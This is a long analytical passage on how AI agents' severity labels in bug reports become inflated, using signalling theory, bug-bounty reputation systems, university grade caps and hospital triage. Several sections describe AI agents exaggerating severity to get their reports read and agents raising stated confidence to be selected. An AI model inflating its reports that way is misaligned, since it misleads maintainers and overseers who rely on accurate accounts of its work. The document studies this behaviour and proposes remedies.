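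If a second, accurate agent sends reports to the same queue and the reports don't name their sender, the reader can't tell whether "high" means high or medium. Discounting every label would underrate the accurate agent's findings, and discounting none would overrate the other agent's. Naming the sender on each report would let the reader discount only the inflated labels.

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies senders who differ both in what they would do if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can exaggerate. As the rewards for a high signal grow, the signal reveals more about who is good at exaggerating and less about what the reader wanted to know. Adding readers can raise those rewards and so make a label less informative for those who already used it. A sender may rate severity fairly honestly when only a maintainer sees the rating, but less honestly once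 customers' contracts use it to set deadlines.

If the reader doesn't know whether an agent inflates its labels, they can't tell whether "high" means high or medium, even when every label comes from that agent. Checking a sample of old labels would show whether it inflates them, but this takes time that the labels were supposed to save, and the answer may change when the developer updates the model.

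### A queue that everybody shares

The reader's attention is a shared resource, and each sender can take more of it, leaving less for the others. Suppose ten agents each send one critical finding and nine less serious ones. The reader has time for ten findings and picks them at random from those labelled "critical".

| Agents that label everything "critical" | Reports read per inflating agent | Reports read per honest agent | Critical findings read, of 10 |
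|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 10 |
| One | 5.3 | 0.53 | 5.3 |
| Nine | 1.1 | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| All ten | 1 | – | 1 |

The first agent to inflate its labels gets about five times as many reports read. When all ten agents inflate, each is back to having one report read, but the reader misses nine of the ten critical findings. No agent can fix this alone, because one that returns to honest labels gets only a ninth as many reports read as before.

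This result depends on the agents, or the people running them, gaining from every report that somebody reads. If an agent cared only about getting its one critical finding read, it would lose by being the first to inflate its labels, because the chance of somebody reading that finding would fall from 100% to 53%.

### What a label has to cost

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked when a signal can separate good senders from bad ones. The senders are job applicants, and the signal is education. In the main example, some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, but the employer can't tell which is which. Education doesn't change an applicant's worth, but an amount $y$ of it costs weaker applicants $y$ and stronger ones $y/2$.

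Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least $y^*$ of education and 1 to everyone else. The weaker applicants won't get that much education if $2-y^*<1$, and the stronger ones will if $2-y^*/2>1$. Both conditions hold whenever $y^*$ is between 1 and 2. The employer then finds that education predicts worth, and has no reason to change the rule.

If education cost both groups $y$, the weaker applicants would stay away only if the required level $y^*$ were above 1, and the stronger ones would enrol only if it were below 1, so no requirement could separate them. Writing "critical" takes no effort whether a flaw is trivial or grave, so the word can't distinguish the two if the sender gains equally from using it for either.

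Making a signal hard to send can leave everyone worse off. In the example, if half the applicants are weak, everyone would earn 1.5 without signalling. With it, the weaker applicants earn 1 and the stronger ones keep less than 1.5 after paying for their education. Sorting bug reports has a benefit that sorting applicants doesn't have for Spence's employer, because urgent bugs get fixed sooner. Still, a rule should make labels no harder to raise than necessary. In the example, a $y^*$ just above 1 already separates the groups, and raising it towards 2 only hurts the stronger applicants.

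### Free labels from a slightly biased sender

Labels that a sender can raise without penalty can still carry some information if sender and reader want nearly the same thing. Crawford and Sobel worked out how much in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In the standard example, an item's severity $t$ lies between 0 and 1, with all values equally common. The sender knows $t$, but the reader can't check it. The reader wants to respond at level $t$, while the sender wants a response of $t+b$, where $b$ is the sender's bias. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the actual response and the one they wanted.

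If the reader believed exact numbers, the sender would add $b$ to each one, so the reader can't believe them. Crawford and Sobel prove that the sender can credibly report only which interval the severity lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof, and the theorem stands.

The reader responds to each label with the midpoint of its interval. For an item exactly on the border between two labels, the sender must be indifferent between them, or the border would move. The response the sender wants, $t_j+b$, is therefore halfway between the two midpoints:

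$$t_j+b=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t_{j-1}+t_j}{2}+\frac{t_j+t_{j+1}}{2}\right)$$

This rearranges to

$$t_{j+1}-t_j=(t_j-t_{j-1})+4b$$

Each label must therefore cover $4b$ more of the scale than the label below it. With a bias of 0.05, each is 0.2 wider than the one below. At most three labels fit, and they cover 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47 and 0.47 to 1. With four, even if the lowest had no width, the other three would need widths of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to more than 1.

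| Sender's bias | Most labels that can keep a meaning | Share of the scale under the top label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 26% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 53% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 70% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 100% |

If a sender wants the reader to treat every bug as more severe than it is by just a twentieth of the scale, the top label ends up covering over half the scale. If the bias is a quarter of the scale or more, the reader learns nothing from the labels. These are the best cases, because labels can be uninformative at any bias if the reader ignores them and the sender therefore has no reason to choose them carefully. The exact figures assume that all severities are equally common, which isn't true of a real list of bugs.

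In this model, the sender prefers only a slightly stronger response than the reader does. An agent that gains whenever its reports are read, like the agents in the shared queue, benefits most from the strongest response regardless of the truth. This amounts to a bias far above 0.25.

### When exaggeration costs something

Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds a cost of lying to the same model. An auditor may punish false reports, faking the evidence may take work, or the sender may simply dislike lying. In Kartik's main example, this cost is $k$ times the square of the distance between the claim and the truth. For items below a certain severity, the sender's claim $\rho$ exceeds the truth by

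$$\rho-t=\frac{b}{k}\left(1-e^{-k\rho/b}\right)$$

Suppose the bias is 0.25, at which labels convey nothing if there is no penalty for exaggerating them. Suppose also that $k$ is 1, so a false claim hurts the sender as much as an equally large error in the reader's response.

| True severity | Sender's claim | What the reader concludes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
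| Anything above about 0.66 | 1 | About 0.83 on average |

The sender exaggerates nearly everything, but the reader can still work out the exact severity of items in the lower two thirds of the scale. Above that, the sender runs out of higher numbers and makes the same claim about every item. Kartik proves that if the scale has a top and telling the truth carries the smallest penalty, no penalty for lying, however large, lets the reader tell all the items apart. A larger penalty does shrink the group of items at the top that share a claim.

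The sender accepts a penalty for exaggerating, even though the reader isn't fooled, because stopping would leave it worse off. The reader expects inflation and would take a truthful claim of 0.50 to mean about 0.28. Readers can also discount an accurate agent's reports in this way when they arrive among those of exaggerators.

When the sender's bias is small, a reader may do better to let the sender choose the response than to ask for a label. With a bias of 0.05, the reader's average squared error is about 0.016 with the three labels and 0.0025 if the sender decides. Kartik credits the economist Wouter Dessein with the general result that letting the sender decide is better if the bias is small enough, which in this example means whenever free labels could convey anything. Lying costs can reverse this result, and labels are better for the reader if $k$ is at least 0.25 and the bias is below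 0.19. By this reasoning, a maintainer who trusts an agent's aims and never audits its labels might as well let it order the queue. But this assumes that the agent knows how severe each flaw is, which the Huntr test gives reason to doubt.

### How far the theory fits trained models

Inflated labels lose information at the top of a scale whatever caused the inflation, because the loss follows from arithmetic. The other results depend on the assumption that the sender is informed and has a stake in how the reader responds.

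A model may have no stake in how its labels are received and inflate them only through misreading or habit. Readers can then discount the labels without prompting it to inflate them further. But Spence points out that applicants can signal without thinking of it as signalling, because they only have to choose what benefits them most. Training on reports that got read could produce the same behaviour in a model with no goals. Some models also respond to stakes when told about them, as Zhou and colleagues' agents did when they raised their confidence by 22 points to be selected.

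An agent may also lack the information to judge severity. Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024) argue that the usual theory leaves out senders who know no more than the reader, and they model them separately. They connect such senders with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, in which the speaker pays no attention to what is true. An agent that rates a flaw from a report with half the facts missing is closer to this kind of sender than to Crawford and Sobel's informed sender. Penalties for lying won't supply the missing facts, though they could train the agent to lower its confidence label.

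Kartik's lying costs also have to be reinterpreted for AI agents. An audit has no effect on a deployed model unless somebody uses the results to retrain it, change its instructions or replace it. Training for honesty might work like an aversion to lying, but nobody has measured $k$, the strength of the lying cost in Kartik's model, for severity labels.

The theory also assumes that readers adjust for inflation, but a program that blocks any release that has a "critical" finding takes the label at face value. Kartik shows that readers who take labels at face value can restrain a sender with a small bias, because exaggerating would get a stronger response than the sender wants. They don't restrain a sender that always wants the strongest response.

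Inflated labels are in one respect easier to correct when they come from AI agents than when they come from people. Copies of one model with the same instructions have roughly the same labeling habits, so a reader can learn a single correction from all their past labels. Bug bounty hunters each have their own habits.

### Rationing the top label

A quota limits how often an agent may use its highest label, much as some universities limit the share of top grades. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) shows why a quota can produce honest labels. In its example, two people must choose between two options, and each may care a little or a lot. If they are asked how strongly they feel, both will claim to care a lot. But if they face two such decisions and each may claim strong feelings about only one, each does best to pick the one that matters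 more to them.

When there are many decisions, Jackson and Sonnenschein give each person a fixed number of claims at each strength, based on how often people really feel that strongly. People then gain nothing by swapping a strong claim for a weak one, and Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that the outcomes approach those of complete honesty as the number of decisions grows.

The budget forces some false labels. Suppose each finding has a 10% chance of being critical, and an agent must label exactly ten in every 100 "critical". The true number will differ from ten by about 2.4 on average, so that many findings will get the wrong label even if the agent is as honest as the quota allows. In a batch of 10,000 with the same 10% quota, about 24 findings, or 0.24%, would be mislabeled on average. A ceiling instead of an exact quota would at least avoid forcing the agent to label minor bugs "critical"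 when fewer than 10% of findings are.

This arithmetic requires cases to be independent, and emergencies often aren't. If a flaw in one widely used library makes 40 products vulnerable on the same day, an agent with ten "critical" labels has to understate 30 of them. In *Dynamic Mechanisms without Money*, Guo and Hörner (2015) study a budget that runs over time, using the example of nurses deciding which patients' alerts to take seriously. Under their best rule, a patient starts with a number of "no questions asked" visits, and each request uses one up. They find that the rule works less well the longer periods of high need tend to last. A patient can run out of visits partway through such a period.

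Theoretical results differ on how much a reader must know to use a quota. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023) finds that fixing how often the reader takes each action remains optimal even if the reader doesn't know the sender's preferences or what information the sender can produce. This is useful for AI agents, because often nobody knows why a model inflates its labels. In *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026), by contrast, the reader gains nothing from linking decisions if the way cases occur together is entirely unknown. Both results can be right because they concern different kinds of ignorance. Together they suggest that a reader using a quota needs good records of past cases more than a theory of the sender.

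A quota also works only if the sender wants its worst findings handled first. If an agent's operator earns the same amount for every report that somebody reads, the agent has no reason to save its ten labels for the ten worst flaws. Giving every agent the same quota is also unfair to one that scans neglected code and finds more flaws that deserve the label.

### Charging for priority

If the top label has a price, senders can use it as often as they are willing to pay for it. Mendelson and Whang (1990), in *Optimal Incentive-Compatible Priority Pricing for the M/M/1 Queue*, study a single server that handles jobs arriving at random from several classes of users. Each class loses a different amount from an hour of delay. They derive prices at which users acting in their own interest choose the priorities that maximize the net value of the whole system.

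Suppose two customers each need an hour of the same engineer's time. One loses $100 for each hour of delay, and the other loses $10. If going first costs $50, only the customer facing the $100 loss will pay, so the more urgent job goes first. Unlike the cost of education in Spence's example, the price is the same for both, but the customer with the more urgent job gains more by paying it.

Charging for priority fails if what a sender will pay doesn't track how serious the case is. A rich company may pay $50 to have a spelling mistake fixed first, while a volunteer project can't afford that for a dangerous flaw. The seller may not want to sort customers either. *An optimal mechanism charging for priority in a queue* (Haviv and Winter, 2020) designs the scheme that earns the most from customers who all mind waiting equally. Under that scheme every customer buys priority, so the result is an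 ordinary queue with a fee.

An AI agent has no money of its own, so charging it for labels changes how it labels only if its instructions or training make it economise, or if its operator steps in. An operator could give the agent a fixed number of tokens to spend on "critical" labels, but this is another form of quota, and the tokens run out in a surge.

A deposit that the sender loses only if the label proves too high comes closer to Spence's condition. Suppose an operator gains $10 when a report goes to the front of the queue and forfeits $40 if the maintainers downgrade the label. If the label has probability $p$ of holding, the operator profits on average when $10 > 40(1-p)$, so $p$ must be above 75%. The deposit works only if maintainers judge labels fairly and have time to do so.

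### Asking for evidence

A false label can be harder to support with evidence than a true one, because nobody can build a working attack on a flaw that doesn't exist. Economists have a stronger result for claims that a sender can prove but not fake, which Kartik traces to work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981. Suppose the reader assumes that any sender who offers no proof has the least serious case possible. The sender with the most serious case will prove it. The remaining unproven cases are then less serious on average, so the sender with the next most serious case also does better to offer proof, and so on until nearly all senders have revealed how serious their cases are.

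Feng and colleagues noted that in bug reports, the burden of proof currently falls on low scores. A rule that required a demonstration for "critical" and started everything else at "low" would shift that burden, so missing facts would lower ratings instead of raising them. GitHub's requirement of a working demonstration is a step toward such a rule.

But demonstrating that a bug is real doesn't always show that it is severe. Crashing a function, for example, doesn't show whether any program calls it or whether an attacker would first need an administrator's password. To support a severity label, the evidence has to show the attack succeeding with only the access a real attacker would start with. Checking the evidence also takes time unless a program can rerun the attack, and language models can write a convincing explanation of an attack that doesn't work.

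The argument also fails when an honest sender can't prove that a case is serious. Early sepsis may not show up in any test, and an exploit for a subtle flaw may take weeks to write. Treating missing evidence as a sign that the case is mild would be reckless in an emergency department. It is less reckless in software, but a maintainer who follows the rule strictly will sometimes leave a dangerous flaw unfixed until someone else has built an attack.

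### A record that follows the sender

Readers can also trust a sender's labels less if its past labels were inflated. Spence notes that signalling costs take the place of a reputation for people who enter a market too rarely to build one. Agents that file thousands of reports could build a reputation quickly.

The bounty platform HackerOne keeps such records. According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, a researcher gains seven points for a report that the project accepts or resolves, and loses five for one it closes as "not applicable" or ten for spam. *Signal & Impact* describes the Signal score as the average of these points per report, from −10 to 7. Projects can refuse reports from researchers whose score over the past year is below a threshold. According to *Signal Requirements*, they can set this threshold anywhere from −1 to 7.

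Node.js, a project that maintains software for running JavaScript on servers, received over 30 vulnerability reports in a month. Its *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) then announced a minimum Signal score of 1.0. This requirement is mild, because a reporter with one "not applicable" report for every accepted one averages exactly 1.0.

Signal doesn't measure inflated severity. HackerOne lists no deduction for a valid report with an exaggerated rating, so a low-severity flaw earns the same seven points whether it is reported as "critical" or "low". Signal also excludes reports closed as "informative", the status projects use for submissions that need no security fix. A researcher with four real vulnerabilities and forty ordinary bugs closed that way has a perfect score of 7. HackerOne's separate Impact score concerns severity, but it rises with the size of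 the bounties a researcher has received, so an exaggerated label that persuades a project to pay more improves the researcher's record.

Even a well-designed score has no effect on a sender who can start again under a new name. In *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick show that cooperation can survive even when new identities are free, if newcomers accept worse treatment until they have a record. They also prove that, in their model, no other arrangement supports much more cooperation. This means that honest newcomers are treated worse because of dishonest ones.

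HackerOne limits researchers below a project's threshold to three trial reports. The limit resets when a project accepts one of their reports, or after a 90-day pause. Node.js at first let newcomers submit freely. Since 19 February 2026, researchers without a Signal score, some of whom will have found real flaws, have had to contact the project's security staff through a chat service instead of reporting through HackerOne.

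Three trial reports do not stop someone with a hundred accounts, so the platforms have made identities harder to get. HackerOne's *Navigating the AI Wave* reports that submissions reached a record in the third quarter of 2026, and that researchers must now verify their identity before submitting to bounty programmes. Public programmes for disclosing vulnerabilities do not require this check, according to Cyber Security News' *HackerOne Requires ID Verification for Bug Bounty Program Submissions*. Bugcrowd, a rival platform, permanently bans accounts that mass-produce submissions and reviews any account with ten invalid reports in a row. A sender could avoid that review by making every tenth report valid.

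Verifying a person doesn't identify the model that wrote the labels. A researcher with an excellent record may switch to a model that exaggerates, and a developer may update a model while the account using it stays the same. The score would then average reports from before and after the change for up to a year. A separate record for each model version and its instructions would be more informative, but the submitter would have to disclose which version wrote the report, and someone using a version with a bad record would have an incentive to name another.

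## What grade inflation shows

Universities have decades of experience with labels that raters can raise without penalty. A teacher assigns a grade, and employers who never see the student's work use it to decide whom to interview. Several universities have also limited how many high grades teachers can give, and their records show how teachers responded.

### How far grades have risen

On a scale where a B is worth 3 and an A is worth 4, the average grade at US colleges and universities rose from about 2.4 in 1960 to 3.0 in 2006, according to *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014). At Harvard, A's rose from a third of all grades in 2010 to over 60% in 2025, according to Axios' *Harvard votes on limiting "A" grades* (2026). In Harvard's philosophy courses, the share rose from 30% to 66% in ten years, Rinard (2026) reports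 in *I Voted for the Cap on A’s*.

Princeton counts A-minus and A-plus as A's too. The share of A's rose from 39.3% in 2005 to 66.7% in 2024–25, according to the Office of the Dean of the College's *Undergraduate Grading Report for AY 2024-2025*. Princeton was deliberately holding grades down in 2005, so the 47% that Wang (2014) gives for 2001–04 is a fairer starting point.

Not all the evidence shows that grades rose. *Is the Sky Falling?* (2013) used four nationally representative samples and found that in the decades after 1972, grades rose at high schools but generally fell at four-year colleges. The dates may explain part of the conflict, since a study that starts in 1972 would miss any rise in the 1960s.

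### Better students or easier grading

Students may get more A's because they have improved. One way to check is to compare the grades of students who did equally well on the same test. *Easy A's, Less Pay* (Denning, Nesbit and colleagues, 2026) does this for high schools in Los Angeles between 2004 and 2013. Grades rose by 0.23 points for students with average test scores and by 0.34 for those with the very highest scores. Average students may have known more in 2013 than in 2004, but the researchers think the top students, whose grades rose more, are unlikely to have improved much.

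The evidence for colleges is less direct. *Lower Bars, Higher College GPAs* (Denning, Eide and Mumford, 2022) found that grades and graduation rates rose together. Changes in students' school preparation and in how many had jobs would have predicted fewer graduates, so the researchers attribute the rise in graduation rates to easier grading.

Some teachers disagree. *A's Are Rising at Princeton, With No Changes in Sight* (Cipriano, 2026) quotes Smita Brunnermeier, an economist at Princeton, who says that grades in her department reflect better exams and theses because students have more resources than they did ten years ago. If she is right, whether the grades are inflated depends on the reference standard. A better thesis deserves a better grade, even if its author is no more able than earlier students.

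Changes in the students can't explain sudden changes in grades, however. Cipriano reports that the share of A's at Harvard fell from 60% to 53% in one semester after the university urged instructors to curb inflation. At Wellesley and Princeton, grades began to fall while people were still discussing limits on them, a year before the limits took effect. Students can hardly have got that much worse in a few months, so teachers must have changed how they graded. That change doesn't prove that the lower grades were more accurate.

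### Why a school gains by inflating

Inflating grades can benefit a school even when employers know that schools do it. *A Signaling Theory of Grade Inflation* (Chan, Li and Suen, 2007) models employers who see how many A's a school gave but can't tell whether it had a strong class or graded leniently.

Suppose a school has 100 graduates a year, and a good graduate is worth $80,000 to an employer and a mediocre one $40,000. The school has 30 good graduates in an ordinary year and 60 in a strong year, and one year in four is strong. It gives either 30 or 60 A's. It wants all its graduates to earn well, but it cares three times as much about a good graduate's pay as about a mediocre one's, perhaps because successful alumni donate more.

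If employers took 60 A's as proof of a strong year, they would pay every A student $80,000. In an ordinary year, the school could then give 30 mediocre graduates an A and raise their pay by $40,000 each without lowering the good graduates' pay. But if it did this every ordinary year, employers would pay A students only $65,000, and the loss to the good graduates would outweigh the gain.

The school therefore inflates in one ordinary year out of three. Half of the years with 60 A's are then really strong, and employers pay $70,000 for an A in such a year. At that wage, inflating gives 30 mediocre graduates $30,000 more each and costs 30 good ones $10,000 each. Since the school counts the second group's loss three times, the two sides balance. In general, the share of ordinary years in which the school inflates is

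$$p=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{\phi_F}{\phi_U}\times\frac{1}{R-1}$$

where $\pi$ is the chance of a strong year, $\phi_F$ and $\phi_U$ are the shares of good graduates in strong and ordinary years, and $R$ is the extra weight on good graduates. If the formula gives more than 1, the school always inflates.

The school would do better if something forced it to grade honestly. Inflating grades neither helps nor hurts it in ordinary years, but in strong years its 60 good graduates each earn $10,000 less than they would if employers could trust its grades.

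A good reputation makes inflation worse in this model. If two years in five were strong, many A's would be easier to believe, and the school would inflate in two ordinary years out of three. Employers who take grades at face value also encourage inflation, while a risk of getting caught discourages it. Chan and colleagues suggest that this risk is why the natural sciences grade more strictly, since exams there show more clearly who is competent.

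One school's leniency encourages another's because employers compare schools. Suppose schools tend to have strong years at the same time. If one school gives many A's and its rival gives few, employers will suspect the first of leniency. Once the rival inflates too, they lose that reason for suspicion. Yang and Yip (2003), in *An Economic Theory of Grade Inflation*, also find that inflation is contagious, and they describe it as free riding on the value of good grades. Stuart Shieber, who chaired Harvard's grading subcommittee, said something similar about Harvard's own teachers: "everyone saw it, but no one faculty member could fix it alone" (Harvard University, *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*).

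Raphael Boleslavsky and Christopher Cotton argue on VoxEU that grade inflation can leave employers better off overall, because schools that are free to inflate grades have more reason to invest in teaching.

### Wellesley's cap

In autumn 2004, Wellesley, a women's college near Boston, capped the average grade at 3.33, a B-plus, in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students. Nearly three quarters of its class of 2000 had graduated with honours, and the college feared that employers would come to see its grades as meaningless. Professors with an unusually strong class could exceed the cap if they explained why in a letter.

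The natural sciences, mathematics and economics were already below the cap, so only the other departments had to lower their grades. Butcher and colleagues compared how the two groups changed after 2004, using over 100,000 grades. This comparison cancels out anything that affected both groups equally.

| Outcome | Change in departments that had to lower grades, relative to the others |
|---|---|
| Average grade | Down 0.17 points |
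| Straight A's | Down 14 percentage points, from 29% |
| C-minus or below | No clear change |
| Enrolment in courses under the cap | Down by almost a fifth |
| Students majoring in the department | Down by more than a quarter |
| Students who "strongly recommend" the teacher | Down 5 percentage points, from about 61% |

Enrolment in advanced courses, which the cap didn't cover, stayed about the same, so the cap probably caused the fall in the courses it did cover. Many colleges use student ratings when they decide on promotions, and small departments need enrolment to survive, so a teacher who grades more strictly than colleagues takes a risk.

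The average hides large differences between students. In the affected departments, Black students' grades fell by 0.36 points and those of students with the lowest verbal test scores by 0.30. Butcher and colleagues give two possible explanations. Generous grading may have hidden gaps in learning, in which case the new grades would help the college direct its support. Or the added pressure may have made these students do worse. The grades alone don't show which explanation is right.

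From spring 2006, average grades in the affected departments again slightly exceeded the cap. The college abolished the cap from autumn 2019 (Shennan, 2019, *Changes to Wellesley College’s Grading Policy*) and now requires departments to discuss their grading every year.

Cornell published the median grade in each course so that readers could judge an A in context. According to research that Butcher and colleagues cite, more students then chose the lenient courses, which sped up grade inflation.

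### Princeton's guideline

In 2004, Princeton's faculty recommended that A-range grades make up no more than 35% of each department's course grades and 55% of its grades for independent work (Eisgruber, 2013, *Charge to the Ad Hoc Committee to Review Policies Regarding Assessment*). The overall share of A-range grades fell from 47% to 40% in 2008–11, then rose to 43% in 2011–14.

The faculty dropped the targets in October 2014, mainly because of how students perceived them. According to Princeton University's *Princeton faculty approves changes to grading policy* (2014), a review committee found that people often mistook the targets for quotas and that students felt they were competing for a limited number of A's. The committee also thought the targets worried applicants. It found no evidence that they had harmed graduates' chances with employers or graduate schools, as one would expect if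 employers allow for a school's strictness.

Departments have set their own standards since then, and two thirds of course grades are now in the A range. Clarence Rowley, who chaired the review, told Cipriano that the committee may have been "overly optimistic" about leaving standards to them.

Some Princeton teachers now use the A-plus to mark the best students in a class, although the university's rules reserve it for extraordinary work. In 2025, eleven departments gave an A-plus to at least a tenth of their senior theses.

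### Harvard's cap

In October 2025, Harvard's dean of undergraduate education, Amanda Claybaugh, published a report arguing that the university owed its students "a functioning grading system". The following May, the faculty voted 458 to 201 to limit A's. From autumn 2027, instructors may give an A to at most $0.2n+4$ of the $n$ undergraduates in a course, which allows six A's in a seminar of ten and 34 in a lecture course of 150. Supporters expect A's to fall to about a third of all grades.

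The four extra A's matter most in small courses, where a class can easily be strong by chance. A-minuses have no limit, so many students who would have received an A may now receive an A-minus. Employers could then pick out the best students but would learn little about the rest. Courses can avoid the cap by grading only "satisfactory" or "unsatisfactory". According to CBS News' *Harvard will cap number of A grades awarded*, the university will reassess the policy after three years.

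Claybaugh has already asked teachers to follow the cap, and some have begun to change how they grade. The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to 'Nudge'* (2026) reports that 150 of 152 courses in music, theatre and visual arts would have exceeded the cap in 2024–25. Peter Simpson, who teaches physical theatre, now gives more weight to attendance and weekly writing, because students can see how these led to a B. He worries that he will have to give his best student a B while a less creative one meets every requirement. The cap may therefore push teachers to grade what is easy to defend instead of what matters most.

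The Harvard Crimson's editorial board objects in *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026) that a common standard needn't produce the same distribution of grades in every course. It gives the example of Mathematics 55, which students enter only with substantial preparation.

By November 2026, Yale was debating whether to follow Harvard in capping A grades, according to The College Fix's *Yale proposal to cap A grades could pit students against each other* (2026).

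### What lenient grading does to students

Lenient grading may also affect how much students learn. Denning and colleagues (2026) estimated how lenient high-school teachers in Los Angeles and Maryland were by comparing the grades they gave with the grades predicted from students' test scores and other characteristics. They then followed the students and separated the effect of lenient grading from the effects of other measured differences between teachers.

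The study looked at students who spent one year with mathematics and English teachers one standard deviation more lenient than average, or more lenient than about five teachers in six. In Los Angeles, these students' test scores the next year were about 0.02 standard deviations lower. In Maryland, they were 0.6 percentage points less likely to be in college a year after they should have finished school, and they earned $56 to $145 less a year over the first six years.

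The paper's headline figure is a combined loss of $213,872 in lifetime earnings for the about 90 students such a teacher has each year, or roughly $2,350 each. This assumes the percentage loss seen in the first six years lasts for the students' whole careers.

Leniency at the pass mark had different effects. A teacher's readiness to let weak students pass had no effect on later test scores. Students of the more lenient teachers were less likely to repeat a year and slightly more likely to finish high school, but fewer of them completed a bachelor's degree.

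Schools don't assign teachers at random, so differences the researchers couldn't measure may explain part of these results. Denning and colleagues cite a study of the US Naval Academy, which does assign instructors at random. Students of generous graders there also tended to do worse in follow-on courses.

Students may learn less when an A is easy to get, because they have less reason to work. Wellesley made the first semester pass/fail in 2014, but its teachers kept recording letter grades. In *Making the (Letter) Grade*, Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2024) found that those grades fell by 0.13 points, which they attribute to students making less effort.

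### From teachers to agents

A lenient grade can lead a student to study less, but an inflated severity label doesn't change the bug. Strict teachers also risk bad reviews from the students they grade. An agent faces similar pressure only if its training rewards high labels or its users prefer them. Users could create that pressure by choosing between models. Cornell students moved to lenient courses once they could see which ones were lenient, and bounty hunters might likewise move to whichever model gives the highest ratings.

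Maintainers are in a position much like that of the employers in Chan and colleagues' model. When an agent sends an unusual number of "critical" findings, maintainers can't tell from the labels alone whether the code it searched is bad or its ratings are lenient. They are more likely to believe an agent that has often been right before, which would let its operator exaggerate more. But unlike employers, who rarely see the exam behind a grade, maintainers can examine the flaw itself and dispute the rating.

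One correction can cover every copy of a model. Wellesley, by contrast, had to persuade some twenty departments to lower their grades by different amounts, and within two years their averages had risen back above the cap. A model with fixed instructions doesn't drift back between updates. However, if one model rates every report in a queue, its errors don't cancel out as they partly do in a student's transcript, which averages the judgements of many teachers.

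## What hospital triage, transplant lists and alarms show

Triage nurses rate many patients too high, even though they have no obvious reason to want a high rating. Unlike a teacher, who has read the whole exam before choosing a grade, a triage nurse has to rate a patient within minutes, usually before any test results arrive.

### Over-triage with nothing to gain

Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, checked the ESI levels that nurses gave in 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California. By their standard, nurses rated 28.9% of patients too urgent and 3.3% not urgent enough.

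The standard was based on the care patients received after triage. Five emergency physicians and three nurses ranked treatments by how critical they were. A program then looked up each patient's most critical treatment and counted the kinds of resource the patient had used, such as blood tests, scans and injections. Clinicians who reviewed 200 records without seeing the program's results agreed with those results in 96% of cases.

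| Level the nurse gave | Too urgent if the patient | Not urgent enough if the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | used fewer than two kinds of resource and had no critical treatment | – |
| 2 | used fewer than two kinds of resource | needed a lifesaving intervention within an hour |
| 3 | used fewer than two kinds of resource | needed any critical treatment |
| 4 | used no resources | used two or more kinds, had a listed treatment or stayed in hospital |
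| 5 | – | used any resource, had a listed treatment or stayed in hospital |

Levels 2 and 3 have the same test for over-triage, so a nurse who moved every level 3 patient up to level 2 would not raise the measured over-triage rate. This leniency is arguably reasonable, since level 2 includes patients who only might be in danger.

The nurse's label may also affect the outcome it is later compared with. Sax and colleagues suspect that poor sorting of mild cases influences how many tests physicians order. If a patient with a minor complaint gets a blood test and an X-ray because of a level 3 rating, the program counts the rating as correct.

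A stricter standard gives a much higher over-triage rate. *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale* judged ESI levels by where patients went after the emergency department, and found over-triage in 65.5% of cases. All 145 patients had chest pain or trouble breathing, which nurses have good reason to take seriously even though nearly half went home.

In the Californian data, nurses over-triaged almost nine patients for every one they under-triaged. Caution may not be the reason, because mild cases are far more common than grave ones, which gave nurses many more chances to rate too high. Among patients who needed a lifesaving intervention in the first hour, nurses put 39% at level 1, 47% at level 2 and 14% at level 3 or below, and caution can't explain those low ratings. Language models also overrate mild cases and use level 1 too rarely in triage.

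It isn't clear that crowding makes over-triage worse. Visits to the 21 departments rose by 14% between 2016 and 2019, while over-triage fell from 31% to 29% of visits. It fell again, to 26%, in 2020, when the pandemic kept people away but also changed which patients came. Both over-triage and under-triage were slightly more common outside office hours. If that was because nurses were tired or busy, the strain led to more errors in both directions. These figures don't measure how full a department was when a particular patient arrived.

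Fear of blame could also cause over-triage, since a nurse faces worse consequences for missing a heart attack than for wasting a bed. The study didn't measure fear of blame. Sax and colleagues instead suggest that over-triage happens because hospitals train nurses more to spot very sick patients than to estimate how many tests a patient will need. Over-triage rates differed 2.5-fold between hospitals that used the same scale, so local habits and differences in patients may also matter.

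How much over-triage hospitals should accept depends on how many extra patients nurses would have to overrate to avoid underrating one more. The overall ratio of nine to one doesn't show that number. Sax and colleagues think hospitals need to know more about how both errors affect patients before setting acceptable levels.

An agent that assumes the worst when facts are missing is in much the same position as these nurses. Both have too little information and nothing to gain from a high rating, so better information should help more than a penalty would. Nurses were 30% more likely to under-triage patients who took insulin or a related diabetes drug, after adjustment for other differences. A note on the nurse's screen might prevent some of those errors.

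Nurses under-triaged Black patients 18.5% more often than comparable White patients and also over-triaged them 4.6% more often. Changing the threshold to raise or lower every rating would reduce one of these errors but increase the other.

### Intensive care as a way up the liver list

Transplant centres gain from rating their patients' need as more urgent. *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (Snyder, 2010) describes a period when about 6,000 people a year in the United States received a liver and more than 2,000 a year died waiting for one. Until 1 March 2002, patients in intensive care ranked ahead of all others in the same area, and each centre's own doctors decided whom to admit to intensive care. According to press reports that Snyder cites, some of the "intensive care" patients at one Chicago hospital spent weekends at home, and one was having dinner in a restaurant when a liver became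 available. The hospital later paid a $2 million fine.

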